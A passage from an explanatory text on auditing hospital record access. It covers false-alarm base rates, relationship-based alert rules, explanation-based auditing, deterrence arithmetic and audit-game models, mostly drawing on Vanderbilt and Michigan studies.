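Improper accesses are rare in hospital logs compared with the huge number of proper ones. Suppose staff open records 1,000,000 times, 100 of them improperly, and a detector catches 90% of the improper accesses but also flags 1% of the proper ones. It raises 90 true alarms (0.9 × 100) and 9,999 false ones (0.01 × 999,900), so only about 0.9% of its 10,089 alarms are correct.

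The general formula is:

Share of flags that are right = (r × d) / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of accesses that are improper, d is the share of improper accesses that the detector catches, and f is the share of proper accesses that it wrongly flags. When r is tiny, f matters much more than d:

| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
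| As described | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches every improper access | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Makes a tenth as many false alarms | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |

For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 proper accesses.

A flag from such a detector is a reason to look further, but not to suspect anyone. A hospital that suspended employees because of a flag alone would do so over 111 proper accesses for every improper one.

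Test results can hide this problem if the test data contain too many improper accesses. Hoang simulated 500 sessions, 99 of them improper, in which staff opened records held by several healthcare providers. Simple rules caught all 99, and about 85% of their flags were correct. That implies roughly 17 false alarms among the 401 proper sessions, or about 4%. At the same rate, a hospital with 1,000,000 accesses, about 100 of them improper, would get about 40,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in 400 would be correct.

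### Rules about relatives, colleagues and neighbours

Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee opened records about 1.8 million times on a working day, and the center's monitoring raised more than 30,000 alerts of various types, far more than its privacy officers could check (Yan, Li and colleagues, *Get Your Workload in Order*, 2018). Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by looking for a personal link between the employee and the patient.

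A few specific rules produce a much shorter list. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, applied four of Vanderbilt's rules to 56 working days in 2017. They counted each pair of employee and patient once a day, which left about 192,000 accesses a day, and treated each combination of links as a separate type of alert:

| Link between employee and patient | Average alerts a day |
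|---|---|
| Same surname | 197 |
| Homes within half a mile | 140 |
| Same surname, same address and homes within half a mile | 43 |
| Same department | 29 |
| Same surname and homes within half a mile | 25 |
| Same surname and same address | 15 |
| Same address | 11 |

Together, the rules flagged about 460 accesses a day, or 0.24% of the total. If they wrongly flagged 0.24% of the proper accesses in the earlier example and caught 60 of the 100 improper ones, 2.4% of the flags would be right, which is better than 0.9%. Proper accesses can trigger the rules because a hospital's staff often live near its patients, and some share a common surname, such as Smith, with many of them.

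The rules also miss employees with no recorded link to the patient, such as former partners and probably most of the staff who opened the Nottingham victims' records. To catch these cases, a hospital needs to know whether the employee had any part in the patient's care.

### Explanation-based auditing

In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) search the hospital's own database for evidence that an employee who opened a chart was involved in the patient's care. If a patient had an appointment with a surgeon, the appointment explains why the surgeon opened the chart. If a nurse works with the surgeon, the same appointment can explain the nurse's access. Their software looks for a chain of records that connects the patient to the employee. A reviewer can then concentrate on the accesses where it finds none.

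Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Appointments, visits, documents and earlier accesses by the same person explained about 90% of the accesses. Many of the rest were by nurses, because an appointment usually names only the doctor. They therefore used software to group employees who tended to open the same patients' charts. One group consisted of people working in psychiatric care, including medical students on placement there that week. With these groups, the method explained more than 94% of accesses.

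The 94% overstates how well the method works, because most accesses were by people who had opened the same chart before. When an employee opened a chart for the first time, the basic explanations covered only 11% of cases. Adding the groups and the records of laboratory tests, medications and scans raised this to about 73%. Accesses by nurses who help with drips across the hospital remained among the hardest to explain, because the data did not record why they had seen each patient.

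Accepting an earlier access as an explanation for a later one is also risky. An employee who looked up an ex-partner in March would have an explanation for every later look, and in the email-warning trial nearly all repeat snooping was on the same patient. A hospital could avoid this by accepting an earlier access only if it was itself explained.

Fabbri and LeFevre tested how often the method explained accesses it shouldn't by adding fake accesses that paired random employees with random patients. Real snooping is harder to detect because snoopers often look up people close to them. If a nurse looked up a colleague being treated on her own ward, the method would probably find an explanation for the access.

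Since 6% of the Michigan accesses is about 270,000 in a week, the method works best as a filter on other alarms. Suppose it clears 94% of the false alarms in the original example and wrongly clears 10% of the true ones. That leaves 81 true alarms and 600 false ones, which raises the share of true alarms from 0.9% to 12%. The gain would be smaller if the false alarms were harder to explain than ordinary accesses, which is likely because the detector flagged them as unusual.

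Other methods look for unusual users instead of unexplained accesses. They would be better at finding someone like the Harris Health employee, who opened the records of thousands of patients, than at finding a nurse whose only improper access all year is to one neighbour's record.

An assistant could add to the false alarms. If an infection control nurse asks one question and the assistant searches 500 charts, the log may contain 500 accesses with no appointment to explain them. The monitoring software should treat the search as one event and show the reviewer the nurse's question.

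### When misuse does not pay

Better detection matters even for snoopers who are never caught, because it changes the risk that all of them take. In the simplest model of deterrence, misuse does not pay if:

p × F > B

Here p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and B is the benefit of the misuse. The formula assumes that people keep the benefit even if they are caught. This is true of snooping, because an employee who is dismissed for it still knows the diagnosis.

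Suppose satisfying their curiosity is worth $50 to an employee, and losing the job would cost them $40,000. Snooping stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds 50/40,000, or one in 800. Suppose also that the hospital's reviewers can check 500 of the 1,000,000 accesses and always recognise an improper one:

| How reviewers choose the 500 accesses | Chance of detecting an improper access | Expected penalty |
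|---|---|---|
| At random from all accesses | 0.05% | $20 |
| At random from the detector's 10,089 flags | 4.5% | About $1,800 |
| At random from the 681 flags left after the explanation filter | 59% | About $23,800 |

If the reviewers choose from all accesses, the gain from snooping exceeds the expected penalty, and doubling the penalty would raise the expected penalty only to $40. If the same reviewers used the detector, the expected penalty would far exceed the gain, even though more than 99% of the detector's flags are wrong.

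Employees don't really calculate what satisfying their curiosity is worth, and they act on the risk they perceive. A hospital with excellent detection may therefore deter few people if it never mentions it, and could deter more by telling staff about its checks and visibly following up on what it finds. A clinical model can affect both the effort of looking through records and the risk of being caught, by making searches faster and by producing summaries that the monitoring software overlooks.

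### Audit games

When a hospital always checks the same things, its staff learn what goes unchecked. Researchers study this problem with audit games, mathematical models in which a hospital with few reviewers chooses what to check and an employee chooses what to do in response.

In Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, the hospital sets a probability of checking each possible target, such as access to a particular record, and a level of punishment. The employee learns these and picks the target with the highest expected payoff:

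p × (Uₐ − x) + (1 − p) × Uᵤ

Here p is the chance that the hospital checks that target, x is the punishment, and Uₐ and Uᵤ are the employee's gains, before any punishment, from a violation that the hospital checks and from one that it doesn't.

A small example shows why the checks should be unpredictable. Suppose a reviewer has time to check accesses to only one of two charts each day. Reading a celebrity's chart is worth 6 to an employee, reading a colleague's chart is worth 2, and the punishment for being caught reading either is 10.

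| Chance that the reviewer checks the celebrity's chart | Payoff from the celebrity's chart | Payoff from the colleague's chart |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −4 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | −3 |
| 70% | −1 | −1 |

The reviewer can deter both violations by checking the celebrity's chart with 70% probability and the colleague's with 30%. If the reviewer always checked the celebrity's chart, the employee could safely read the colleague's, and if the checks were split equally, reading the celebrity's chart would still be worth the risk. The hospital can publish the 70/30 odds without weakening the deterrent, because the employee still does not know which chart the reviewer will check that day.

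Harsh punishment can make a workplace fearful, which is a reason for a hospital not to simply punish more harshly and check less, as the example might suggest. Blocki and colleagues include a cost of punishment in their model to represent the effects of this fear, such as lower productivity. In a hospital, fear could also harm patients, if a nurse hesitates to open a chart that she needs.

Yan, Li and colleagues applied a similar model to Vanderbilt's alerts. Their auditor randomly chooses the order of alert types to check and limits the time spent on each, so that the most common type does not take up the whole day. They sampled 50 employees and 50 patients and assumed that every employee was willing to snoop. In the model, 90 checks a day were enough to deter all of them, although the rules raised about 420 alerts on an average day. Starting with the most serious type every day worked badly,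 because employees could predict it and snoop in a way that raised a different type of alert.

The researchers chose the values of the benefits and penalties themselves and describe them as ad hoc, so the result of 90 checks is not a guide to staffing a real hospital. The finding about predictable checks is more likely to hold elsewhere because it depends less on the exact values.

In a later model, when an access looks suspicious, the system decides immediately whether to warn the user that the access may be investigated, and the user can then continue or stop. This resembles break-the-glass, but the system chooses when to warn instead of warning everyone who opens a certain kind of chart. Yan, Xu and colleagues tested the model on Vanderbilt's data. When the penalty for deterring an honest user was set low, adding warnings improved the auditor's average score by 16% with a limit of 30 checks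 a day and by 77% with a limit of 70. The score combines this penalty with the assumed harm from snooping, so a 77% improvement does not mean that snooping fell by 77%.

As with the warning screen in Porto, warnings may deter some people who have a good reason to look. Under Vanderbilt's existing system, users stopped in 18.6% of cases when warned. Very few suspicious accesses are real misuse, so most of the users who stopped were probably honest.

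These models assume that employees calculate correctly. Yan, Xu and colleagues call their own assumption of a perfectly rational attacker strong and say it could lead to unexpected losses. The models also assume that a check reveals the truth, but a reviewer may not be able to tell whether an emergency doctor opened a former patient's chart to learn from the case or out of curiosity. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists checks with uncertain or partial results as an open problem.

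Choosing reviewers who know the work is one way to get clearer answers. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only some of the targets, such as a manager who checks only their own staff. A ward manager may know at once that a nurse was covering for a sick colleague, while a central privacy office might need a day to find out. But a manager may want to protect a friend, or may be the person snooping.

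### People whom audit does not deter

A penalty deters people only if they expect to suffer it and take it into account. Outsiders such as ransomware groups usually don't expect to be punished, so the prospect of a log review is unlikely to discourage them. Reviewing logs can still help the hospital notice an intruder early.

When someone uses a stolen login, the log records the account owner's name, so investigators may question the owner first. The HHS Office for Civil Rights found in 2024 that compromised credentials were still one of the main ways into healthcare networks. Investigators can look for signs that the owner was elsewhere, such as a login from home while the owner was in surgery. This would be harder if a colleague used an unlocked computer on the same ward. The hospital can restore some deterrence by making logins harder to steal, for example by requiring a second proof of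 identity, because more people would then have to act under their own names.

People who have left the organisation have less to lose, even if they use their own logins. The former contractor at Gulf Coast could not be dismissed but could still be prosecuted. A hospital can deal with this risk more reliably by closing accounts on the day people leave.

Addiction can make the benefit of stealing a drug feel overwhelming and the penalty remote. A nurse in withdrawal who takes an opioid gets relief within minutes, while an investigation may be months away. The nurse may take the drug despite knowing exactly how the hospital compares cabinet records with charts. The comparison is still worth making because it can reveal the theft before a patient goes without pain relief or the nurse takes a fatal dose.

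A crisis can also make audit a weaker deterrent. A parent who works at the hospital and believes that their missing child is in the emergency department will probably open the chart even if policy forbids it. A patient who asks a chatbot for a means of suicide has little reason to fear losing access to the portal. A reviewer who reads that conversation a week later may be too late to help.
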